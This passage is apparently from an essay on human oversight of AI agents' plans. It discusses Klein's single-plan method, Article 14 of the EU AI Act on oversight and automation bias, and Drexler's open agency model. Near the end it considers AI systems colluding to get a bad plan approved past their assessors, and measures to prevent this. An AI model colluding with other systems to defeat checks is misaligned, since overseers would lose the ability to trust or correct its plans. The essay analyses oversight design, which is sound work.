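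Klein reported that Swedish army staffs using a version of this method planned about 20 per cent faster, without producing worse plans. But Klein helped design the method, and an exercise can't fully show how a plan would do in combat. The time saved is also less than one might expect from preparing one plan instead of three, perhaps because a staff still has to understand its mission, write orders and coordinate its units.

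This is the best practical argument for reviewing one plan thoroughly instead of several superficially. But it depends on an experienced commander who can recognise a good plan, as the hotel experts and the veteran of twenty database moves could. It also depends on the commander choosing the plan's direction, which happens when he or she orders a single course of action. The hospital manager who receives the weekend move has left that choice to the agent.

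### What the EU asks of human oversight

Rules written for AI take a different approach. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able, as far as is appropriate, to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the article calls automation bias
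- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop the system safely

Article 14 doesn't require a system to offer alternatives, or a reviewer to consider any. An approval screen with one plan, a clear explanation and a reject button could comply. The article requires something like a second opinion only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. In most cases, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but they don't have to be shown a second candidate.

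The duty concerning automation bias is also limited, because it requires providers to enable people to remain aware of the bias, and awareness doesn't necessarily change what people do. Recchia and colleagues' participants knew that their AI was sometimes wrong, yet checking its answers didn't make them more accurate than the AI. A provider could reasonably test whether reviewers catch planted errors, but the article doesn't specify such a test.

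Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that year as part of the EU's "digital omnibus" postponed it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for the sensitive purposes listed in the act, such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. An agent that moves an appointment database probably wouldn't count as high-risk, however much harm a failed move could do.

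### Drexler's open agency model

The researcher Eric Drexler has proposed making alternatives part of the AI system itself. In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), he argues for picturing advanced AI as an "open agency" rather than a single agent that forms and carries out its own plans. An open agency is a set of separate AI systems with limited roles, organised more like an institution than a mind.

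At the hospital, the manager might start by describing the goal and the limits. Several AI systems would propose plans, and different systems would assess each plan's costs, risks and hidden assumptions. The manager and the technical staff would compare the results, ask for changes and choose a plan. Other systems would then carry out defined parts of it, while people and further systems checked progress. The system that wrote a plan would not approve it, and would gain no general authority to act if its plan were chosen.

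Drexler's approach pairs rival proposals with critiques and separates the roles that a coding agent now combines. It resembles a well-run version of the two older duties, except that a federal agency or a commander's staff often writes the alternatives to its own proposal, while Drexler wants proposals from diverse sources.

One objection to Drexler's open agency is that people may not use it. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that can act for themselves will outperform those that only advise, so competition will favour them. A hospital that waits for several plans, assessments and a meeting will move more slowly than one that lets an agent start work. Drexler answers that an open agency can still delegate bounded tasks. That answer is more convincing for a database move planned over weeks than for a cyberattack that defenders have to stop in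 seconds.

A more serious worry is that the separate systems might not be independent and could cooperate to get a bad plan approved, especially if they are copies of one model. Drexler argued in *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022) that developers can make this difficult by using systems with different training and goals, and by limiting what they remember and how they communicate. Those measures help less with honest mistakes that the systems share. If the proposers and assessors all learned to assume that old records always have postcodes, the weekend move could pass every check without any collusion.

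The people who make the final choice are another weak point. An open agency could give the manager five plans and fifteen assessments, and the manager might just pick the plan with the highest score. The assessing systems would then be making the decision, even though the manager signed off on it. Drexler expects AI to help people understand the options, but the manager would have to trust or check that AI output too.
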